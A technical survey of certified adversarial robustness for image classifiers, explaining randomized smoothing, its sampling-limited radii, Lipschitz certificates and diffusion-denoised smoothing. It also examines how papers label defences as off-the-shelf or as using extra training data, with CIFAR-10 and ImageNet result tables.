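# Certified robustness with and without extra training data: the role of off-the-shelf pretrained models

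## How certified accuracy is defined and measured

An attacker can usually make a neural network mislabel a photograph that it would otherwise label correctly by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to see. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. A certified defence is a classifier that comes with a proof, worked out separately for each image, that no perturbation below a stated size can change its answer.

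Some certified defences train their own networks, while others combine public pretrained models, which were often trained on far more images than the benchmark provides. A high score may therefore be partly due to the method, the pretrained model or the extra images, and separating these effects requires a clear idea of what the score measures.

### Perturbations and proofs

The size of a perturbation here is its ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value of every pixel. Colour values run from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a perturbation of size 1.0 could change one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. At size 0.5, modern undefended classifiers often have an accuracy near 0%, according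 to Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*.

Most defences are empirical. The most successful kind, adversarial training, finds adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training set. The evidence for an empirical defence is that attacks on it have failed, but a better attack might still break it. Cohen and colleagues list several such defences that stronger attacks later broke. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) still argue for proofs on the grounds that heuristic defences are unreliable.

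A certificate covers every perturbation inside the radius, including those from future attacks. It covers only perturbations that are small in the chosen norm, so it may not cover a slight rotation of the image, which changes many pixels. It guarantees that the prediction stays the same within the radius, but the prediction may still be wrong. Current certification methods are conservative, so failure to certify an image does not prove that a successful attack exists.

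The field mainly uses two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, so random guessing scores 10%. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, so random guessing scores 0.1%. Classifiers usually process ImageNet images at 224 × 224 pixels.

### Randomized smoothing, step by step

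Most certified results on ImageNet use randomized smoothing. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence with a guarantee derived from differential privacy, and Cohen and colleagues then proved the tight guarantee that the field now uses.

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g gives an image x the label that f most often gives to noisy copies of x, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and drawn independently for every colour value. The certificate applies only to g, and f may be as fragile as any other network.

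Nobody can compute g exactly when f is a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image, run f on each, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many of them f gives the candidate label.
3. Turn that count into pA, a lower bound on the true probability that f gives a noisy copy the candidate label.
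4. If pA is above one half, return the candidate label and a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because the count that picked the winner would tend to overstate its probability. The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard interval for counts of successes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that controlling the risk of a false certificate requires an interval with exact coverage, meaning that its chance of missing the true value is provably at most the stated error rate α. The usual α is 0.001, so each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

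The radius comes from this formula:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pB is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It maps 0.5 to 0, 0.84 to about 1, and 0.9987 to about 3.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies also shifts by δ, and the new cloud overlaps the old one. The defender knows only that f gives the candidate label on a share pA of the old cloud. The worst f consistent with this is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, so the attacker pushes the cloud straight toward the region where f gives the other label. For this f, the candidate's share after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(pA).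 Any other f with the same pA does at least as well.

The argument holds regardless of how f works or where it came from, so a defender can use a pretrained model. The radius is also the largest that the vote probabilities alone can guarantee, because for any larger perturbation there is a base classifier with the same probabilities whose smoothed prediction would change.

In practice most work uses a simpler form. Cohen and colleagues set pB to 1 − pA, as if all the remaining votes went to a single rival, and the formula becomes

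R = σΦ⁻¹(pA)

They found that the remaining votes mostly go to one rival class, so the short form usually gives nearly the same radius as the full formula. The short form gives a smaller radius when the votes scatter across several classes. For example, with pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.10, the full formula gives a radius of about 0.58σ, while the short form certifies nothing.

Certified accuracy at radius r is then the share of test images that the procedure labels correctly, without abstaining, and with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 it is the clean accuracy of the smoothed classifier. (Strictly the score is approximate, since a few certificates could be false. Cohen and colleagues show how to correct for this and find the difference negligible.)

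Certification is slow. In one set of experiments on a 2019 graphics card, certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, so the experiments covered the full CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 ImageNet images. With 500 images, a score near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so small gaps between ImageNet results deserve little weight. For the narrower question of whether an image is robust at one given radius, *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) reduces the computation by drawing samples only until the answer is statistically clear.

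Using the classifier takes much less computation than certifying it. With 100 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues got a prediction on ImageNet in 0.15 seconds and an accuracy of 65%, while abstaining on 12% of images. An attacker can force the sampled classifier to abstain by moving an image to a point just inside the certified radius where the vote is nearly tied, even though the ideal g would still answer correctly.

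### How the sample count caps the radius

The radius depends very unevenly on pA. With σ = 0.25, 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, the simplified formula gives the following.

| Correct votes out of 100,000 | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.06 |
| 90,000 | 0.32 |
| 99,000 | 0.57 |
| 99,900 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |

The last row gives the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify at σ = 0.25. Even if f labels every possible noisy copy correctly, a sample of n copies supports a lower bound of at most α^(1/n) on the probability of the correct label. With n = 100,000 this bound is about 0.99993, which corresponds to 3.81 standard deviations, and multiplying by σ gives a radius of 0.95. At the same σ, the maximum falls to 0.80 with 10,000 copies and 0.62 with 1,000.

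| Noise level σ | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies | 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.60 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 2.46 | 3.20 | 3.81 |

Drawing more samples is an inefficient way to increase the maximum certifiable radius. Certifying a radius of 4σ instead of 3.81σ takes about 220,000 noisy copies of the input, and certifying 5σ takes about 24 million.

This explains why certified accuracy in published results declines gently with the radius and then drops to zero all at once. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and 0.0% at radius 1.0, because the procedure could not have certified any image at that radius, however robust. The ceiling also makes certification harder at radii just below it. Carlini and colleagues drew 100,000 copies per image on CIFAR-10 but 10,000 on ImageNet, where their largest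 radius was 3.0, at σ = 1.0. With α = 0.001, an image can be certified at that radius only if no more than 3 of its 10,000 votes go to other classes. With 100,000 copies, about 100 votes could go to other classes, a share more than three times as large.

The radius rises steeply as pA approaches 1, which is also a reason to distrust the average certified radius, a single number that many papers have used to rank defences. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds 0.76σ to its radius. This raises the average as much as taking a hard image's radius from 0 to 0.76σ. A classifier that gives every image the same label can have an arbitrarily large average radius, given enough samples. They also found that the training methods with the best averages did worse on hard images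 than plain training on noisy images. Certified accuracy at stated radii is harder to inflate in this way, because an image counts only once at each radius, however far beyond it the certificate reaches.

### Why more noise certifies further and costs accuracy

The certified radius is proportional to σ, so more noise can give a larger radius, but f then has to classify noisier images. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 norm of about 14, while the certified radius is at most 0.95. At σ = 1.0, the noise obscures much of the image, so f makes more mistakes, and g does too as a result.

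The 2019 results of Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-10 make the exchange visible. The figures are certified accuracies in percent.

| σ | Clean | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by 30 points but gives certificates at radii where the σ = 0.25 classifier has none. Later work has improved on these numbers. At radius 0.5, where the best of the three rows has 43%, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) reached 70.7% without extra data in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*. On ImageNet at the same radius, the best result rose from 49% in 2019 to 71.1% in 2022, though the 2022 result used extra data. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports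 a new state of the art on both benchmarks. The trade-off between accuracy and radius remains despite these gains. In the 2022 ImageNet results, clean accuracy falls from 82.8% at σ = 0.25 to 60.0% at σ = 1.0.

Larger images can be certified at larger radii because an object stays recognisable under more noise when more pixels depict it. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this, in which doubling the resolution in each direction lets a smoothed classifier keep its predictions and double its certified radius. This helps explain why ImageNet tables commonly run to radius 3.0 while CIFAR-10 tables often stop at 1.0. It also means that certifying the same radius on both benchmarks is not an equivalent result.

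Published tables partly hide this trade-off. They usually report, at each radius, the best result from running a defence at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. For the table above, that would give 61, 43, 32 and 22 at radii from 0.25 to 1.0. No single classifier achieves all four results, and anyone who deploys the defence has to pick one σ. Reporting the best result at each radius is one of several habits that distort comparisons, and it can also lead to errors. The summary table of Cohen and colleagues lists σ = 0.5 as the best choice for ImageNet at radius 2.0, but σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.91. Their detailed results show that the 19% came from σ = 1.0.

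A recent line of work tries to choose the noise for each image separately. In the scheme of Sun, Mao and Vechev, one smoothed classifier selects a noise level for the image, and a second labels the image using that level. The proof holds as long as the selected level stays constant around the image, so the certified radius is the smaller of the radius within which the selection cannot change and the radius within which the label cannot change. The error rates of the two steps add up. On CIFAR-10, the scheme achieved relative improvements over earlier image-dependent methods of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75, with about 60% more computation at inference. It eases the trade-off across a set of images, but each image still has a best value of σ, and going above it still loses votes.

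### Diffusion models

Smoothing needs a base classifier that copes with Gaussian noise, and diffusion models, which are widely available, are trained to remove such noise. A diffusion model is an image generator with a fixed schedule of noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on, rising from almost nothing to a level at which the picture has vanished. In training, the program takes a clean image x, picks a step t on the schedule, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σₜ, and gives the network the noisy image and the noise level. The network estimates x, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate. (Many models estimate the noise instead, which is equivalent because subtracting it gives the image.) To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and moves down the schedule, applying the network at every step. A class-conditional model also receives a label, such as "truck", and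 so learns to remove noise from pictures of that class. Certified defences mostly use the network only to estimate a clean image from a noisy one, at whatever σ the smoothing requires.

### Certificates without sampling

The main alternative to smoothing bounds how fast the network's output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than Kd. Suppose there are two classes, and f(x) is positive for one and negative for the other. To change the prediction, an attacker has to move f(x) to zero, which takes a perturbation of size at least |f(x)|/K. This is a certified radius, equal to the output margin divided by the Lipschitz bound. With more classes, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, compare the predicted class with each of the others and keep the smallest radius.

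A useful K is hard to obtain. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid bound, but often a very loose one. Ten layers that could each double a distance give K = 1,024, and a margin of 5 then certifies a radius of about 0.005, even if no real input comes near that worst case. Lipschitz networks avoid this by using layers that have a constant of 1 and preserve distances as nearly as possible, so the product stays at 1 and the bound is close to the network's true constant. This restricts what the network can compute, and an ordinary pretrained classifier does not meet the restriction. Papers on Lipschitz networks mostly report results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42), which rarely match the radii in smoothing tables.

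A certificate of this kind needs no noisy copies and has no error rate. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, and that lowering the error rate would take significantly more noisy copies. The second claim looks overstated. The ceiling depends on α^(1/n), so cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same ceiling. But no number of copies brings the error rate to zero, and smoothing does require the heavy computation that they also object to.

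Both certificates rely on a Lipschitz bound. Salman and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for each class, Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed vote share has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. The gap between these values for the top class and the runner-up can therefore shrink at a rate of at most 2/σ. Dividing the gap by 2/σ gives (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), the radius of Cohen and colleagues. In smoothing, the noise provides the Lipschitz bound for any base classifier, whereas in a Lipschitz network the bound has to come from the network's own layers.

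## What counts as off-the-shelf and what counts as extra data

A smoothing certificate holds for any base classifier, regardless of who trained it or on which images. Reports of certified accuracy therefore need to state separately where the models and the training images came from.

### Two independent properties

An off-the-shelf model is one that other people trained for another purpose and that the defender uses with its weights unchanged. Several research groups have released classifiers that they trained on noisy images for randomized smoothing. These are not off-the-shelf in this sense, because their developers built them for the defence.

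Extra data means training images from outside the benchmark's training set. It includes the images used to train a pretrained component, even if the defender never works with them directly. On CIFAR-10, any training image beyond the official 50,000 counts as extra data.

Neither property implies the other, and CIFAR-10 has an example of every combination.

| | Benchmark images only | Extra data |
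|---|---|---|
| **Trained for the defence** | Noise-trained classifier | SmoothAdv with additional images |
| **Off-the-shelf** | DDS with a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 | DDS with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k |

The noise-trained classifier in the first cell is the kind Cohen and colleagues used in 2019, trained from scratch on noisy copies of the benchmark's images. SmoothAdv, which Salman and colleagues introduced the same year, also trains its own network, but on adversarial examples against the smoothed classifier. Carlini and colleagues list it twice in their CIFAR-10 comparison. The version with extra data certifies 63.4% of images at radius 0.5, and the version without certifies 57.6%. Carlini and colleagues do not identify the extra images.

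The bottom row is the paper's own defence, diffusion denoised smoothing (DDS). It uses a public diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy in a single pass, then a public image classifier to label the result. Neither model's weights change. With Wide-ResNet-28-10, a convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-10, the whole defence is trained only on the benchmark's own images. With ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on the roughly 14 million images of ImageNet-21k, the defence uses extra data. Switching from Wide-ResNet-28-10 to ViT-B/16 raises certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.0%, although the two classifiers differ in design as well as in data.

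### What the pretrained components learned from

A few public models recur in this literature. In *DensePure*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) reused the diffusion models and classifiers from DDS. Their method denoises each noisy copy in several steps, repeats this 40 times with fresh randomness, and takes a majority vote. They also tested convolutional classifiers on both benchmarks.

| Component | Benchmark | Accuracy without a defence | Training images | Extra data |
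|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, 50 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | n/a | CIFAR-10 | No |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | CIFAR-10 | No |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | 97.9% | ImageNet-21k, then CIFAR-10 | Yes |
| Diffusion model, 552 million parameters | ImageNet | n/a | Probably ImageNet | Probably not |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | ImageNet | 81.5% | ImageNet | No |
| BEiT-large | ImageNet | 88.6% | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | Yes |

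ImageNet-21k is also called ImageNet-22k, and Xiao and colleagues use both names. The dataset is about 280 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set and 11 times the size of ImageNet's. Carlini and colleagues took the ViT from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. Someone else had already adapted it to CIFAR-10, so they could use it unchanged.

The entry for the large diffusion model is inferred, because neither the DDS paper nor the DensePure paper states the model's training data. The model comes from Dhariwal and Nichol's 2021 work on generating ImageNet images, so it was probably trained on the benchmark's own training set.

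"BEiT-large" is the name of a design, and models with that design have been pretrained on very different amounts of data. In *BEiT*, Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021) pretrained large models on three collections. At a resolution of 384 × 384, accuracy was 86.3% with ImageNet's own 1.2 million images, 88.4% with 14 million images, and 89.3% with a private set of 70 million, though the two bigger runs also had small improvements to the architecture. The 88.6% that Carlini and colleagues quote matches the 14-million-image model at 512 × 512. That model was trained on ImageNet-21k for 150 epochs without labels and then 90 epochs with them, so it used outside labels as well as outside images.

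BEiT also relies, less visibly, on the data used to train its image tokenizer, a separate program that turns each patch of an image into one of 8,192 codes. Pretraining hides about 40% of the patches and trains the network to predict their codes rather than their pixels. For their main results, Bao and colleagues used the public tokenizer that OpenAI had built for DALL-E, its text-to-image generator, instead of training their own.

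OpenAI's tokenizer was trained on image-text pairs from the internet, partly from a public dataset called Conceptual Captions, according to its *Model Card*. *LAFITE* (2021) reports that DALL-E as a whole was trained on 250 million such pairs, though that figure is not specific to the tokenizer. So even the BEiT model pretrained only on ImageNet depends indirectly on images from elsewhere, because they shaped the codes it learned to predict.

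The tokenizer's data seem to have made little difference to accuracy. Bao and colleagues retrained a tokenizer on ImageNet without labels and got 82.70%, against 82.86% with OpenAI's. *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?* (2021) replaced the tokenizer with simple substitutes that need no pretraining, such as matching each patch to one of a set of patches drawn at random from the training images, and accuracy did not fall significantly. Both experiments used a smaller BEiT and measured accuracy on ordinary images, so they do not rule out an effect on noisy or denoised ones. But the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k are a much larger concern than the tokenizer when comparing defences.

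### Why "no additional training" does not mean "no additional data"

Carlini and colleagues stress that a defender can use DDS without fine-tuning or retraining, but the data label depends on all the data used to train the weights, even if others did that training years earlier. A defender who downloads the ViT does no training and still benefits from 14 million outside images, while one who trains a network from scratch on noisy CIFAR-10 images may need days of computation but uses no outside data.

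Using an off-the-shelf model is easy to mistake for using no extra data, because nobody has to collect an image and the code for the defence is under 15 lines long. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that additional data is well known to improve robustness, and they added the Wide-ResNet experiment on CIFAR-10 to find out how much of their result depended on the classifier's pretraining. They report no such control for ImageNet, where their results rely on BEiT-large. Xiao and colleagues later ran one, testing both DDS and DensePure with Wide-ResNet-50-2.

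A defender can also train further without new data, for example by fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet on denoised copies of images the defence already uses from CIFAR-10's training set.

### How papers apply the labels

In their comparison tables, Carlini and colleagues use a tick or a cross to show whether each defence uses extra data, and a circle to show whether it is off-the-shelf. The circle is empty for models trained specially for smoothing, full when both the denoiser and the classifier are off-the-shelf, and half full for cases in between. The half-full cases include the original denoised smoothing of Salman and colleagues (2020), who put their own denoiser in front of a public classifier, and ACES (2022), which chooses for each input between a robust classifier and an accurate off-the-shelf one.

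Later papers simplified this scheme. Xiao and colleagues dropped the data column, used only a tick or a cross for off-the-shelf status, and mentioned ImageNet-22k in the caption instead. Chen and colleagues restored the data column in 2024 but kept the plain ticks.

| Defence | Carlini and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothMix | Not off-the-shelf, no extra data | Off-the-shelf | Off-the-shelf, no extra data |
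| Denoised smoothing, custom denoiser | Partly off-the-shelf, no extra data | Off-the-shelf | Off-the-shelf, no extra data |
| SmoothAdv with additional images | Not off-the-shelf, extra data | Not listed | Not listed |
| DDS with a ViT | Off-the-shelf, extra data | Off-the-shelf | Off-the-shelf, extra data |

In the disagreement over SmoothMix, Carlini and colleagues are right to label it a noise-trained classifier with no extra data. For each training image, the method in *SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) searches for an adversarial example against the smoothed version of the current network. It then blends the image with that example and trains the network to be less confident on the blend, while also training it on ordinary noisy copies of the image. Jeong and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 this way on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90. They used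 pretrained models only to evaluate some rival methods, by downloading the networks that those methods' inventors had released.

The wrong tick probably spread by copying. Chen and colleagues say they took the certified accuracies in their table from the DensePure paper, and they may have copied the label too. The error affects their comparison with earlier defences. In their simple baseline, a diffusion model cleans the image and then classifies it. They write that this baseline beats "nearly all" earlier defences that are off-the-shelf and use no extra data. At radii 0.75 and 1.0, SmoothMix is the only defence listed in that group that beats it. If SmoothMix had been labelled correctly, the baseline would have beaten every earlier defence in the group at those radii, and the group's results before 2024 would have looked much weaker.

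The missing SmoothAdv row also matters because every defence with extra data in Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table is off-the-shelf. A defender can also use outside images when training a network from scratch, but a reader of the table could easily conclude that they only enter through pretrained models.

Whether a method counts as using extra data also depends on the set-up. Chen and colleagues label DDS and DensePure as using extra data on CIFAR-10, but not in their ImageNet experiments at 64 × 64 pixels. Both labels are correct, because the ImageNet experiments paired the methods with small convolutional networks and used no outside images. Anyone quoting a DDS result therefore needs to say which classifier it used.

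### Borderline cases

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 classifiers on images that they had first noised and then denoised, and they concede that the result is "not strictly 'off-the-shelf' anymore". The main reason for keeping the label is that, as they say, this step takes negligible compute next to training the original models, so nearly everything in the defence still comes from a public download. But fine-tuning changed the weights for the sake of the defence, which is also what distinguishes noise-trained classifiers from off-the-shelf ones. The distinction can be slight, since the ViT had also been fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and counts as off-the-shelf because other people did this, on ordinary images, for ordinary classification.

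Custom denoisers are similarly hard to label. Salman and colleagues trained theirs on Gaussian noise for use in smoothing, so half of the defence is purpose-built and a half-full circle seems fair. But denoised smoothing can protect a classifier that its owner cannot or will not retrain, and for that owner a full tick is accurate enough. The label also depends on who did the training, which has no effect on robustness. Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 to study different noise levels. One of these models used the standard range of noise, as a public model would. A defence built on it would work in the same way as DDS, but under a strict reading its denoiser would still count as custom.

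It can be unclear whether generated images count as extra data. A defender can sample a million images from a diffusion model and train a classifier on them. If the diffusion model learned from outside images, the defence uses extra data under any definition. If it learned only from CIFAR-10, everything in the new images comes from the 50,000 originals and the generator's design. But the new images are not in the benchmark's training set, and competing classifiers did not have them. It is also unclear how to fill in the off-the-shelf column, because the generator is a pretrained model that contributes to the defence without being part of it.

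## Classifiers trained on noisy images, without pretrained parts

Classifiers trained on noisy images don't need public pretrained models or extra data, so their scores are the baseline for judging whether either helps.

### Why ordinary training fails under noise

A network trained only on clean images is almost useless as a base classifier. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) measured this at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, smoothing a network trained without noise gave a clean accuracy of 8.4%, slightly worse than guessing, while smoothing one trained with noise gave 63.4%. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.4% and 56.5%.

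A network trained only on clean images behaves more or less arbitrarily on noisy ones. Cohen and colleagues point out that natural images and their noisy versions occupy almost entirely separate regions of the input space. In an image with d colour values, Gaussian noise nearly always has a length close to σ√d, or about 97 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture at σ = 0.25, so practically no noisy copy lies near the original.

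Their remedy, taken from Lecuyer and colleagues, is noise augmentation. Each training step adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image x, at the σ that certification will use, and keeps the label. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss, −log F(x + δ)_y, where δ is the noise and F(x + δ)_y is the probability the network gives the correct label y.

This loss is only loosely related to the goal. Over many steps, training minimises the average of −log F, whereas smoothing depends on the average of F itself. Because −log is convex, the average of −log F is an upper bound on the loss that matters, −log of the average of F. Lowering it therefore helps, but it has no term that favours a large certified radius. Cohen and colleagues suspected that training directly for certified accuracy would do better.

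### SmoothAdv: attacking the smoothed classifier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, confirmed that suspicion with SmoothAdv. For each training image x, they look for the nearby image that most damages the averaged prediction:

x̂ = argmax over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of −log E[F(x′ + δ)_y]

Here E is the average over the noise, and ε limits the size of the attack. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so training proceeds as follows:

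1. Draw m noise vectors, with m between 1 and 8.
2. Starting from x, take T small steps that raise −log of the mean of F(x′ + δ)_y over those m vectors, staying within distance ε of x.
3. Add the same m noise vectors to the resulting x̂ and train the network on these m noisy images with the original label.

The logarithm has to stay outside the average. Cohen and colleagues tried an attack with the logarithm inside, and it worked poorly. A plausible reason is that a single noisy copy with a tiny probability can dominate an average of logs, even though it accounts for only one of the smoothed classifier's votes. With one noisy sample (m = 1), the two versions are the same. As an attack, SmoothAdv with one sample was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base classifier, and it grew stronger up to about 128 samples. Salman and colleagues found that using more samples in training also tended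 to give higher certified accuracy.

The proof still comes from smoothing the finished network, so a weak attack during training can lower accuracy but cannot invalidate a certificate. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier did noticeably worse, because it trains the network to resist attacks on single images rather than attacks on the vote over noisy copies.

Salman and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet. They kept the network designs of Cohen and colleagues, so the gains come from the training. The votes also became more decisive, and for the best CIFAR-10 classifiers at the same radius, certification abstained on 3.3% of images, down from 15.2%.

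### Losses and ensembles that steady the vote

Zhai and colleagues dispensed with the attack in MACER (2020) and put the certified radius into the loss. Let z be the network's average prediction over a batch of noisy copies, z_y its value for the correct class and z_c its highest value for any other class. The loss for one image is

−log z_y + (λσ/2) · max(0, γ − [Φ⁻¹(z_y) − Φ⁻¹(z_c)])

The part in square brackets, multiplied by σ/2, is the radius formula of Cohen and colleagues with average probabilities in place of vote shares, because counted votes would give no gradient to train on. The second term applies only to images that the smoothed network already classifies correctly, since a wide radius around a wrong answer is not useful. The constant λ sets the weight of robustness against accuracy. The threshold γ limits the reward for a wide margin, which could otherwise grow indefinitely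 because Φ⁻¹ has no upper limit as a probability approaches 1.

Jeong and Shin's Consistency (2020) adds a simpler penalty to noise augmentation. Sun and colleagues give it as

λ · E[KL(F̄ ‖ F(x + δ))] + η · H(F̄)

where F̄ is the average prediction over the noise. The KL divergence measures how far each noisy copy's prediction strays from that average, and the entropy H measures how undecided the average is. Two noisy copies per image are enough to estimate both. SmoothMix (2021), described earlier, returns to adversarial examples in blended form.

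Ensembles reduce the same unsteadiness by averaging several networks. If k networks have outputs with variance v under the noise and pairwise correlation ρ, their average has variance v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). In Boosting (2022), Horváth and colleagues average the outputs of several noise-trained networks before each vote. Averaging stops helping when the networks make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues address this in DRT (diversity-regularized training, 2021), which penalises networks whose margins shrink under the same perturbation and rewards wide margins. With either method, certification takes about k times as much computation.

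Carlini and colleagues collected the published results. The figures are certified accuracies in percent, without extra data, at the best of σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 for each radius. On CIFAR-10:

| Method | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation (2019) | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 67.4 | 57.6 | 47.8 | 38.3 |
| MACER (2020) | 71.0 | 59.0 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
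| Consistency (2020) | 68.8 | 58.1 | 48.5 | 37.8 |
| SmoothMix (2021) | 67.9 | 57.9 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| DRT (2021) | 70.4 | 60.2 | 50.5 | 39.8 |
| Boosting (2022) | 70.6 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 38.8 |

On ImageNet, with the SmoothAdv figure at radius 1.0 taken from the detailed results of Salman and colleagues:

| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation (2019) | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
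| SmoothAdv (2019) | 56.0 | 43.0 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 20.0 |
| MACER (2020) | 57.0 | 43.0 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Consistency (2020) | 50.0 | 44.0 | 34.0 | 24.0 | 17.0 |
| SmoothMix (2021) | 50.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 20.0 |
| DRT (2021) | 46.8 | 44.4 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Boosting (2022) | 57.0 | 44.6 | 38.4 | 28.6 | 21.2 |

Most of the progress came from SmoothAdv. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, it improved on noise augmentation by nearly 15 points, and the next three years of work added fewer than 3 more. On ImageNet at the same radius, the best later methods are one point ahead of SmoothAdv, which is well within the sampling error of a 500-image test.

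### What half a million extra images added

SmoothAdv also allows a rare comparison of results with and without extra data under roughly the same method. With extra data, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74.9% at radius 0.25, 63.4% at 0.5, 51.9% at 0.75 and 39.6% at 1.0. These figures are 7.5, 5.8, 4.1 and 1.3 points higher than without the extra data.

The extra data were almost certainly 500,000 unlabelled images that Carmon and colleagues gathered in 2019 from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 also came from. Salman and colleagues tried three ways of adding data, and the clean accuracies in Carlini and colleagues' comparison match those of the runs that used these images.

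In this method, called self-training, an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 first predicts a label for each of the 500,000 new images, so they need no human labels. SmoothAdv training then draws each batch at random from either CIFAR-10 or the new images, and multiplies the loss on the new images by 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0.

Salman and colleagues also tried pretraining on ImageNet. They shrank its images to 32 × 32 pixels, trained networks on them with SmoothAdv for 150 epochs, replaced the 1,000-class output layer with a ten-class one, and trained for 30 more epochs on CIFAR-10. Their table gives results for both sources of data, in percent.

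| Training | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 | 29 | 18 |
| With ImageNet pretraining | 80 | 62 | 52 | 38 | 30 | 19 |
| With 500,000 unlabelled images | 80 | 63 | 52 | 40 | 29 | 19 |
| With both | 81 | 63 | 52 | 37 | 29 | 18 |

The figures at radius 0.25 are higher than those of Carlini and colleagues, probably because Salman and colleagues also tried σ = 0.12. Two very different collections gave nearly the same gain, and combining them added almost nothing.

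Part of the decline with radius may come from the set-up. Salman and colleagues used a single noise sample per image in all the self-training runs, to save computation, but tried up to eight without the extra data. The 38.3% at radius 1.0 matches the result of a network trained with eight. Among their ten-step runs with one sample and no extra data, the best results with σ of at least 0.25 are about 64, 53, 46 and 35%. Compared with these, the unlabelled images add roughly 11, 10, 6 and 5 points. These differences overstate the gain a little, because the self-training search covered more settings, but they suggest that 1.3 points is too low an estimate at radius 1.0.

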